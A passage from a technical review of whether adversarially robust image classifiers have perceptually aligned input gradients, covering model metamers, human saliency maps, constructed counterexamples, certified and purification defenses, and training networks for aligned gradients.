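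About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for the last layers. The networks classified these metamers as reliably as the photographs. Neither training without labels nor training networks to rely less on texture solved the problem.

Adversarial training made metamers significantly easier for people to recognize in all five vision networks in the first comparison. This wasn't obvious in advance, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore, whereas an unrecognizable metamer shows that the network also ignores changes that people notice. Ilyas and colleagues had seen a similar contrast by eye when they matched the last hidden layer's response, and this experiment confirms it with participants. Metamers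 from late layers were still harder to recognize than photographs, even though participants had only 16 answers to choose from.

Training with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't bring this benefit. This need not conflict with the results on randomized smoothing, because the noise there was much larger. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 3 changes each value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by only about 2 of 255 levels, while the noise used by Kaur and colleagues had a standard deviation of at least a quarter of the pixel range.

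Feather and colleagues also checked whether robust training makes metamers easier to recognize only by removing fine grain. They added a smoothness penalty when making metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, an early convolutional network. People recognized these smoother metamers better, but not as well as those from an adversarially trained network. Removing grain explains some of the improvement, but probably not all.

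Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognizable. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant ($P = 0.099$). With so few networks, a moderate relationship remains possible. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but that robustness itself isn't the cause.

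They supported this conclusion with two modified versions of AlexNet. One blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other, VOneAlexNet, begins with a fixed block modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. In their tests, the two networks were about equally robust, but people recognized the first network's metamers much better, mainly at intermediate layers. However, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, excluded seven networks with the same kind of cortical block because AutoAttack wouldn't run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier tests overestimated the block's robustness. If so, the two versions of AlexNet may not have been equally robust.

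Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, and found that people recognized the same metamers that the other networks did. This suggests that each ordinary network ignores differences between images in ways peculiar to it, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

### The regions people use

Comparing a saliency map with human perception requires a record of which parts of an image people find informative. The largest such record comes from ClickMe, an online game in which a player marks parts of a photograph and a neural network tries to recognize the object from those parts alone. Averaging over players gives a map of the probability that each pixel is marked, and the dataset contains these maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players tended to mark the faces of animals and the functional parts of objects, such as the blade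 of a shovel.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these maps with the input gradients of 84 networks, 13 of them trained for robustness to noise or adversarial examples. For each image, they ranked the pixels by importance to people and to the network, and correlated the two rankings. They then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the players, so that a score of 100% means a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

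The highest score was 38%, for a DenseNet121, which corresponds to an actual correlation of about 0.25. None of the robustly trained networks scored higher. Because people tend to mark the middle of a picture, Fel and colleagues also tested the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map.

A gradient can look well aligned to most viewers and still score poorly on this measure. For example, the thin lines of a gradient that traces the whole outline of a dog would correlate poorly with a map that marks a broad patch over the dog's face. The maps also record only where the evidence is, not whether changing those pixels along the gradient would make the picture look more like a dog.

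Still, gradient maps can score much higher. Fel and colleagues developed the neural harmonizer, a training term that pushes a network's gradient map towards the human maps at several levels of detail. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) lists a transformer trained this way with a score of 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy of 75.7%. The low scores of robust networks therefore aren't just due to the limits of gradient maps.

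Linsley and colleagues then compared the human maps with attacks instead of gradients. For 283 networks and 1,000 images, they looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that altered the prediction, then correlated its size at each pixel with the ClickMe map. More accurate networks needed larger changes, but those changes matched the human maps less well. Four adversarially trained ResNets also needed large changes, which agreed only moderately with the human maps and altered the background at least as much as the object.

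This seems to conflict with the results of Gaziv and colleagues, but the experiments differ in important ways. Linsley and colleagues trained their robust networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which Gaziv and colleagues found less effective at shifting people's answers. They also stopped at the smallest successful change, which need not contain any complete feature of another class. Their attack took only three steps and may have missed smaller changes, so the sizes they report are rough measures of robustness.

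Both sets of results may be right. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta found that robust training moved more of the gradient inside the box around the object, which can happen without concentrating the gradient on the parts that people mark. A robust network may use features that people can see but would not choose as the best evidence.

### Robustness and overall agreement with people

Hoak and colleagues asked whether networks that resemble human or monkey vision are also more robust. They took 118 networks and 106 tests from Brain-Score, which compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also tests them on engineering tasks. They measured the networks' robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

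Average agreement with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average agreement with behaviour explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. For stronger attacks, many individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness. A few tests predicted robustness well, including those that measure whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, as people usually do. The strongest attack changed each pixel by only one of 255 levels, so the study mostly compares degrees of weak robustness. It also tests networks' responses, not their gradients.

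The title of a more recent paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), states its conclusion. In its experiment, 64 people chose between two categories for images from a set of 1,008 and rated their confidence, with ten people judging each image. Confidence ratings allow a finer comparison than labels alone, because a network can choose the same categories as people but with high confidence on images that people find ambiguous.

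### Between classifying and modelling images

If gradients look meaningful because a classifier contains a good density model, training the density more strongly should bring the network closer to people. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested a version of this idea with joint energy-based models, which can learn to classify images and model their density at once. They maximized

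$$\alpha\, c \log p_\theta(x) + (1 - \alpha) \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $c$ keeps the two terms' effects on the weights comparable in size. At $\alpha = 0$ the network learns only to classify, and at $\alpha = 1$ it learns only the density. They trained networks at 11 values of $\alpha$, keeping the design and data the same within each task, and compared them with existing records of human judgments:

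| Task | What people did | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, or whether a distortion was visible | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated how shiny 50 computer-generated surfaces looked | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 51 people per image | 0.8 |
| Altered images | Classified blurred, rotated or otherwise changed pictures | 0.5–0.6 |
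| Shape and texture | Classified objects covered with another object's texture | 0.5–0.6 |
| Diagnostic regions | Marked informative parts in ClickMe | 0.3 |

Agreement peaked at an intermediate value of $\alpha$ on every task. The poor result at $\alpha = 1$ is uninformative for tasks that require class labels, because the part of that network that assigns them was never trained. On the shape and texture task, the preference for shape rose steadily with $\alpha$, so the intermediate optimum apparently also depends on accuracy. The gloss and similarity results are more convincing, since those tests could use the network's internal features.

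The ClickMe result is the most relevant to input gradients, and it counts against the simplest density explanation. A little density training helped, but beyond $\alpha = 0.3$ the maps became less focused on the parts people had marked. This makes sense if people mark what distinguishes a class. The gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which leaves out what the classes have in common, would then match their marks better than the gradient of a density model.

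However, these maps aren't ordinary input gradients, because Chang Ortega and colleagues made training on ImageNet practical by giving their networks compressed codes from an autoencoder instead of images. They computed derivatives with respect to the code and used the decoder's derivatives to turn them into pictures. Every map therefore lies in the tangent space of the images the decoder can produce, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The maps at $\alpha = 0$ were still diffuse and fragmented, which supports Bordt and colleagues' view that lying in the tangent space isn't enough to make an explanation good.

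The study also didn't vary adversarial training, so it can't show that robust classifiers benefit from an intermediate amount of density modelling. Part of the improvement may also have a simpler explanation. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wolff and colleagues in which low-pass filtering an ordinary classifier's input partly reproduced the human-like behaviour of generative models.

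### Measuring similarity with another network

Several comparisons use a computed distance in place of human judgments. LPIPS, which Srinivas and colleagues used to compare gradients with the score, itself relies on a neural network's responses at several layers. The evidence that it agrees with people comes from about 484,000 similarity judgments, of the kind in the table, on small patches of distorted photographs. A gradient displayed as an image looks quite different from such a patch, so the agreement may not extend to gradients.

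Model metamers are pictures that produce nearly the same response in a given layer of a network. Metamers matched at a late layer can look unrelated to people, so a similarity measure that compares only late layers could wrongly rate them as alike. LPIPS is less prone to this error because it also compares early layers, and metamers matched at early layers remain recognizable.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured people's sensitivity directly by altering photographs to change the texture statistics in an early, middle or late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Eight participants saw the original and the altered picture, then a third picture identical to one of them, and had to say which one it matched. The size of the change varied with the participants' answers until they were right about 71% of the time.

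Changes based on the early layer had to alter the pixels more before people noticed them. Kamao and colleagues conclude that this robust network matches human vision less well in its early layers than in its later ones. The main experiment had no ordinary network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the match comes from robust training.

The same data can be used to test LPIPS. At the threshold, people found all the changes about equally hard to detect, so a distance that matched their sensitivity should have given all the changes similar values. LPIPS and DISTS, another network-based measure, both gave larger values to the early-layer changes. Some of the mismatch may be because the participants saw the pictures outside the centre of their vision, where people perceive less detail.

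## Robust classifiers without aligned gradients

Etmann and colleagues describe interpretable saliency maps as a general property of highly robust networks, not just a side effect of adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues more cautiously take their results on smoothed networks as support for a similar conjecture. A single robust classifier with meaningless gradients would refute the general claim. Such classifiers are easy to construct in theory but harder to find among trained networks.

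### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the class probabilities, and therefore the classifier's robustness, unchanged. But as Srinivas and Fleuret point out, the gradient of each logit $z_c$ becomes $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. If $g(x) = \langle v, x \rangle$, where $v$ is a picture of a teapot multiplied by a large number, every logit gradient at every image will look like a teapot.

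This example rules out any proof that robust classifiers must have aligned logit gradients. Averaging over noisy copies of the image wouldn't remove the teapot, because it is the same at every input, but using the loss gradient does, because $g$ cancels. The example also shows that robustness doesn't require a good implicit density.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a fast, faint sine wave to alter the loss gradient as well. For a classifier with two classes, let $h = z_A - z_B$ be the difference between the logits, and change it to

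$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) + 0.001 \sin(100{,}000\, x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is one pixel value. The prediction can change only where $h$ is within 0.001 of zero, which is nearly a tie. If $h$ stays above 0.001 everywhere in the ball around an image, the altered classifier is robust there too. Yet its gradient gains a component of $100\cos(100{,}000\,x_k)$. For comparison, suppose a classifier is linear near a CIFAR-10 image and has a lead of 10 that survives changes of up to 8/255 to every value. The sizes of its gradient's entries can then add up to at most 319, or about 0.1 per value.

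At some frequencies, the alteration does not change the outputs on stored images. Pixel values in an 8-bit image are all multiples of 1/255. At a frequency of $2\pi \times 255 \times 62$, or about 99,337, the added sine wave is zero at every such value, but its slope there is about 99. Adding one wave per pixel, weighted to form any chosen picture, would put that picture into the gradient at every 8-bit image without changing the outputs on those images.

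### What smoothness adds

These constructions work because robustness limits a classifier's predictions throughout a ball, whereas the gradient describes its behavior only at a point. To connect the two, one has to limit how fast the gradient can change. Suppose $h$ is positive everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an image, and its gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ against the gradient lowers $h$ by at least $\varepsilon\|\nabla h\| - \lambda\varepsilon^2/2$. Since $h$ must remain positive,

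$$\|\nabla h(x)\| \le \frac{h(x)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For the sine wave, $\lambda$ is ten million, so the bound allows almost any gradient. Robustness alone therefore cannot determine the gradient at a point. Even for a linear classifier, the bound limits only the gradient's length, so a theorem about its direction would also need assumptions about the data.

Adversarial training seems to provide much of the smoothness in practice, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it sharply reduces the curvature of the loss. But Srinivas and Fleuret note that when a network is very confident, its loss gradient is close to zero, so small irregularities left by training can dominate the gradient even if the network is fairly smooth.

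Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood effectively removes the sine wave. Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 multiplies the wave by $e^{-500{,}000}$. More generally, randomized smoothing guarantees that the gradient of a smoothed class probability is no longer than $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 0.80 for $\sigma = 0.5$, however irregular the base network is. Adversarial training encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

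### Robust patterns that people overlook

Smoothness does not help if the classes differ in a robust pattern that people can't see. Suppose we randomly choose +1 or −1 for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel color image. We then add 2/255 times this pattern to every photograph in one class and subtract the same amount from every photograph in the other. Each value changes by only two brightness levels, which is hard to see, but the change to the whole image has an $\ell_2$ length of 3.0.

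If the photographs themselves contain almost none of the random pattern, a linear classifier that measures it is nearly perfect, with a margin of about 3. Researchers often use 3 as the radius for $\ell_2$ adversarial training on ImageNet. The classifier's gradient is the pattern, which looks like noise. The same classifier is fragile against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can reverse the pattern by changing each value by slightly more than two levels.

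This example is most damaging to the argument of Tsipras and colleagues that a network that ignores the features people ignore must rely on the features people see. It also contradicts the hypothesis of Srinivas and colleagues that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, because the gradient points exactly along a pattern that is pure signal, yet it is not perceptually aligned.

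Photographs don't come with hidden textures of this kind, but their backgrounds often correlate with the class. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can make a model rely on such backgrounds more. They study a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, such as the object, and "spurious" features that correlate with the core ones but add no information. If the features and the noise are Gaussian, the expected squared error under an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ is

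$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ contains the weights, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$ and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The attack thus acts as a penalty on the size of the weights. Spreading the weight over the object and the background makes the model less accurate on clean data, but forces an $\ell_2$ attacker to spread its budget too.

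For example, suppose the object and the background are each a single feature with variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the target is the object feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary training gives the weights $(1, 0)$. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker of size 1.05, the best weights are $(0.40, 0.24)$, so 26% of the squared gradient falls on the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can alter the background without altering the object any less, so the background gets no weight unless its scale is more than 1.25 times the object's.

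Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, using a dataset of objects pasted onto new backgrounds from either the object's own class or a random class. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones lost more accuracy with random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. In relative terms, a ResNet-50 trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had already found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to noise in the background, relative to noise in the foreground.

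This seems to conflict with the BlockMNIST result, where robust gradients highlighted only the digit. But the extra pattern in BlockMNIST contained no information about the class, whereas real backgrounds do. A robust network may ignore uninformative features and still rely on ones that are only correlated with the class.

A correlated pattern can create robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, and in the strongest version they made 95% of the images in five classes redder and 95% of those in the other five greener. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack rose as the correlation grew stronger, by up to four times as much as accuracy on clean images. The tint raised one color channel by 0.25, an $\ell_2$ length of about 8, so a small attack can't remove it. They didn't measure gradients, but a network that relies on the tint should have a gradient that is partly a uniform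 color.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) used a robust classifier's gradient to find a spurious feature in ImageNet. Moving photographs towards the class "Granny Smith" revealed that the classifier had learned to associate watermarks with these apples, because of a bias in the training images. The gradient is meaningful because a viewer can recognize the watermark, but the gradient doesn't show an apple.

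### Trained networks with poorer gradients

The excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues are weak counterexamples, because they lost accuracy along with perceptual alignment. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable and has zero gradient. Srinivas and colleagues also measured robustness by the networks' response to random perturbations, which gives little information about their response to strong attacks.

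Many networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks remain accurate under AutoAttack. Duan, Chen and colleagues, in *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats*, found that a few features dominate the predictions of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, measured this with the Gini coefficient of the gradient map, which is 0 if all pixels matter equally and close to 1 if only one pixel matters. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the coefficient was 0.54 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.93 for an $\ell_\infty$-trained one. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images, with coefficients of 0.53 and 0.67 respectively.

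A linear classifier shows why this might happen. The worst $\ell_\infty$ change shifts its score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and penalizing that sum tends to push many weights to zero. Training against $\ell_2$ changes penalizes the weights' Euclidean length instead, which favours spreading them out. Concentrated weights make the score more sensitive to random noise. If 100 pixels have weights of 0.01 each, independent noise of standard deviation 1 shifts the score by about 0.1, but if one pixel has all the weight, the shift is about 1. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the pixels with the largest gradients, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's error rose to around 70%.

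To reduce this concentration, they trained $\ell_\infty$-robust networks to imitate the gradients of an ordinary network. The loss was

$$L(x', y) - \lambda \cos\left(\nabla_x z_y^{\text{robust}}(x),\; \nabla_x z_y^{\text{ordinary}}(x)\right),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image. If robustness depended on having aligned gradients, one would expect the imitation to be costly. With the strongest setting, however, accuracy under attack fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.2%. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.69. The gradient's total size stayed at about 2% of the ordinary network's, so the extra term mainly changed how the gradient was distributed.

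This result is the closest to an empirical counterexample, but the gradients didn't turn into noise. At moderate settings they highlighted regions such as a bird's wings, and included less of the background than the ordinary network's maps. A network can raise the cosine similarity without closely copying the ordinary gradient, and the main comparison relies on a single measure of accuracy under attack. Still, the result suggests that quite different gradients are compatible with nearly the same robustness, which is a problem for any explanation in which robustness alone determines the gradient.

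### How the norm affects the drawing

Robust networks also differ in how well they can be used to alter images. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, $\ell_2$-trained networks were more effective than $\ell_\infty$-trained ones at changing what people reported seeing, and they could turn horses into zebras where an $\ell_\infty$-trained network failed. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) calls $\ell_2$ robustness necessary for images that convincingly show how a picture would have to change to belong to another class.

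Part of the difference can come from how one follows the gradient. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is $(3, 1)$. The step that raises the score fastest is proportional to $(1, 1)$ if an $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change, to $(3, 1)$ for an $\ell_2$ ball, and to $(1, 0)$ for an $\ell_1$ ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. An $\ell_{1.5}$ ball gives $(9, 1)$, which concentrates the change on the more important pixel more than the $\ell_2$ step does but still changes the other.

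Boreiko and colleagues compared three of these norms on the same robust ImageNet classifier. With $\ell_1$, a few pixels took on extreme colors. With $\ell_2$, changes spread across the whole picture, including the background, and with $\ell_{1.5}$ they stayed mostly on the object. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged pictures for 94 targets and found 38% of the $\ell_{1.5}$ pictures realistic, compared with 34% for $\ell_2$ and 24% for $\ell_1$. But they saw meaningful features of the target class about equally often with $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_2$, in 63% and 64% of cases.

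The training norm also affects image quality. Boreiko and colleagues fine-tuned an $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 to resist attacks in several norms. Its clean accuracy fell only from 57.9% to 57.5%. The average FID improved from 16.4 to 14.8 for $\ell_{1.5}$ images, but only from 15.6 to 15.5 for $\ell_2$ images.

The density explanation doesn't easily account for this dependence, because the data have the same score whatever attack the network trained against. The off-manifold robustness explanation doesn't involve a norm either. The explanation based on robust features fits better, since the allowed changes determine which features are robust. But it doesn't predict that $\ell_2$ training will produce the better images. Training with $\ell_2$ also made networks rely more on backgrounds, so a network can evidently produce good images of objects while giving too much weight to their surroundings.

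### Networks with proven robustness

Some training methods optimize a guarantee instead of resistance to a particular attack. The simplest is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker can reach, then computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Training minimizes the cross-entropy for the worst logit differences within the computed ranges. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that errors in these ranges accumulate, so the final range is often much wider than the true one. For example, suppose two hidden units both equal $x$ and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but if $x$ can vary by 0.1 either way, IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it ignores that the units move together.

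The resulting robustness holds against every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) combined IBP with a tighter bound. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2 of 255 levels, this reduced the verified error, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, from 55.88% to 46.03%.

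Little is known about these networks' gradients, since work on certified training concentrates on error rates. One reason to expect aligned gradients is that a ReLU unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero is linear throughout the ball, so a network made mostly of such units can't contain a fast sine wave. But nothing in the bound favours patterns that people recognize, and the loose ranges may push the network into the excessively robust regime. A network with proven robustness and noisy gradients would be an especially clear counterexample, because no better attack could show that it wasn't robust.

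1-Lipschitz networks also have proven robustness, and more is known about their gradients. Those trained with an optimal transport loss have clear gradients, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as naturally aligned. The Lipschitz limit can't be the whole reason, since $0.001\sin(1{,}000\,x_k)$ also has a slope of at most 1, yet its gradient oscillates rapidly. To see whether averaging over noise still changes the maps, Serrurier and colleagues measured the distance between each plain saliency map and its SmoothGrad version. On pictures of clothing, the distance was about nine times smaller for the transport-trained network than for an ordinary one, but on ImageNet it was only 14% smaller.

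The two 1-Lipschitz networks trained with conventional losses in the eyeglasses experiment come closest to a certified counterexample. They suggest that the margin alone does not explain alignment, but the evidence is weak because it comes from visual inspection of images from one task.

### Defenses that clean the input

Another kind of defense leaves the classifier alone and repairs the image first. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which works in three steps:

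1. Add Gaussian noise to the possibly attacked image, enough to drown out the perturbation.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve what the image shows. According to *NADD* (2026), this trade-off limits how well such defenses resist stronger attacks. The defenses are also difficult to evaluate, because random noise and long chains of computation are known to cause gradient masking. DiffPure's own tests therefore computed gradients through the entire cleaning process. These systems are robust to some extent, but their robustness is less secure than that of adversarially trained networks.

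Whether a cleaned-input system lacks aligned gradients depends on which gradient one means. The ordinary classifier's own gradient still looks like noise. For the whole system, with $P$ the cleaning step and $J_P$ its matrix of derivatives, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, z_c(P(x)) = J_P(x)^\top\, \nabla z_c(P(x)).$$

In a simple case, denoising removes most of the unwanted part of the gradient. If the data are Gaussian, the best one-step denoiser multiplies a feature of variance $s^2$ by $s^2/(s^2 + \sigma^2)$. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, setting $\sigma = 0.5$ changes the gradient from $(1, 10)$ for the classifier alone to $(0.80, 0.38)$ for the denoiser and classifier together, which is much closer to the visible difference between the classes.

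The off-manifold robustness explanation predicts the same for photographs, because a good denoiser suppresses changes that leave the manifold. No published study seems to have examined what these gradients look like. If they were noisy even after averaging over many runs, that would weaken this explanation more than the others.

### Data other than natural images

The evidence is thinnest outside photography. Robust networks have shown clearer gradients on medical scans, but these are also images. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) lists studies that applied purification to tissue images, three-dimensional data and sound, but the success of a defense on sound doesn't mean that its gradient is meaningful to a listener. It isn't clear what perceptual alignment would mean for a table of blood-test results. The cosine between the gradient and the shortest path to another class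 could be a substitute, since measuring it doesn't require a human viewer. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used this measure on X-rays.

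## Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust

In theory, a classifier can be robust without aligned gradients, but aligned gradients could still be enough to make a classifier robust. If so, training a network to have them would make it robust even without perturbed images in its training data, and people could judge a network's robustness by looking at its gradients.

Aligned gradients should make a linear classifier more robust. By the formula of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, the combined margin of two images from different classes is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction from one image to the other. If the images are 10 apart, raising the cosine from 0.02 to 0.3 raises the combined margin from 0.2 to 3.

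For a non-linear network, the gradients at the training images guarantee nothing about the space around them. Suppose the training images are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and a classifier predicts the class from the sign of

$$h(x) = x_1 - 5\left(1 - \cos(100\,x_2)\right).$$

The gradient at both images is $(1, 0)$, which lies exactly along the path between the classes. But changing $x_2$ by 0.0065 flips the prediction for the image $(1, 0)$. Whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust therefore depends on how trained networks behave near their training images, which has to be tested experimentally.

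### Training a network for aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They trained networks on ordinary images with the loss

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_c \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x z_c(x),\; g_c(x)\right)\right],$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the direction in which the image should change to look more like class $c$. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the added term doesn't directly penalize large gradients. Nobody knows the right direction for a photograph, so they tried four approximations:

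- towards one arbitrary training image of class $c$
- towards the mean of all the training images of class $c$
- towards the image with the smallest pixel distance in a sample from class $c$
- a diffusion model's score for class $c$ minus its score for images in general

The diffusion-based direction estimates the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier for noisy images, as in the denoising formula.

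Ganz and colleagues first checked by eye that following the trained networks' gradients drew features of the chosen class. It did, even far from the training images, where the added term had no direct influence. They then measured accuracy under AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
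| One image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain these figures. Training for aligned gradients made the networks much more robust, but reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust.

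The method did even better in two settings that are difficult for adversarial training. A vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 85.8% clean accuracy and 61.0% under the $\ell_2$ attack with the diffusion-based directions, compared with 72.8% and 43.0% with $\ell_2$ adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images of 96 by 96 pixels, the diffusion-based directions gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 66.0% under attack, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for adversarial training. Part of the advantage comes from a weak baseline, because adversarial training needs a lot of data.

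The results were weaker on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion-based directions gave 29.3% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, slightly below the 30.5% from adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they gave 25.2% under the $\ell_2$ attack but only 5.5% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

Shaping the gradient can also help a network that is already robust. When Ganz and colleagues added their term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, from 57.4% to 62.7% under the $\ell_2$ attack, and from 83.0% to 84.6% on clean images.

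Networks trained for aligned gradients also resisted some unfamiliar attacks better. Under attacks of $\ell_2$ radius 1, the ResNet-18 trained with diffusion-based directions kept 30.4% accuracy, while the one adversarially trained at radius 0.5 kept 18.8%. Adversarial training at radius 1 would be a fairer comparison, and Ganz and colleagues expect it would do better but greatly reduce clean accuracy.

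### Direction or smoothness

Even though the added term ignores the gradient's length, it may shorten the gradient indirectly. Suppose a linear classifier has to give scores of 3 and −3 to two images that are 10 apart. If the cosine between the gradient and the path is $\cos\theta$, the gradient must have length

$$\|g\| = \frac{6}{10\,\cos\theta}.$$

The gradient's length falls from 30 to 2 as the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.3. A well-aligned gradient can therefore separate the classes without being large, and making it larger than necessary would do little to reduce the cross-entropy. Conversely, Walker and colleagues showed that penalizing the size of the gradients improves their alignment.

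The target directions may also make the network smoother in another way. If the class means are $r_c$ and the logits are $z_c(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\|x - r_c\|^2$, the gradient of each logit is exactly $r_c - x$, the direction towards the class mean. The difference between two logits is then

$$z_A - z_B = \langle x,\; r_A - r_B \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|r_B\|^2 - \|r_A\|^2\right),$$

which is a linear function of the image. The classifier just picks the nearest class mean. The cosine term allows other solutions, and such a simple classifier would do badly on CIFAR-10, so the cross-entropy term pulls the network away from it. But the example shows how the targets can encourage smooth logits whether or not anyone recognizes the class means.

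The results with simple targets fit this interpretation. An arbitrary image of each class worked about as well as the class mean, although a single image represents its class poorly. The nearest neighbour gave the least robust ResNet-18, even though it should give the best estimate of the path to the other class. The direction to the nearest neighbour can change abruptly between similar images, because their nearest neighbours may differ, whereas the direction to a fixed image changes gradually. The differences in robustness are small, but they suggest that smoothly changing directions matter more than an accurate path.

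The transformer provides the best evidence that the choice of direction matters too. Its accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack was 14% to 15% with the three simple targets, compared with 61.0% with the diffusion-based directions. However, the diffusion-based directions carry information from another model. They raised the transformer's clean accuracy by 5 points over ordinary training, so it must also have learned something about the classes from them.

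The diffusion-based directions are not entirely independent of robustness. Ganz and colleagues rejected robust teacher networks as a source of directions because using them would have made the experiment circular. The diffusion model had no adversarial training, but its directions come from visibly noisy images. The optimal classifier's output for such images changes slowly as the image changes, so the network was in effect imitating a smooth classifier.

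One could separate the effect of smoothness from that of perceptual alignment by training a network's input gradients to match directions that vary smoothly but have no meaning, such as a different pattern of random blobs for each class. If the network became just as robust as one trained with meaningful directions, perceptual alignment would not be the cause. Ganz and colleagues did not include this control or report the length of their networks' gradients or the curvature of the loss.

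Walker and colleagues tested a related idea on tabular data, where human recognition doesn't apply. They used recursive feature machines, which repeatedly average their own gradients to learn which features matter. Starting this process from the covariance of the training data raised the average cosine between gradient and data point from 0.31 to 0.38. As expected, the share of correct predictions that a PGD attack could flip fell, but only from 71.6% to 68.3%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%.

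### Edges as the target

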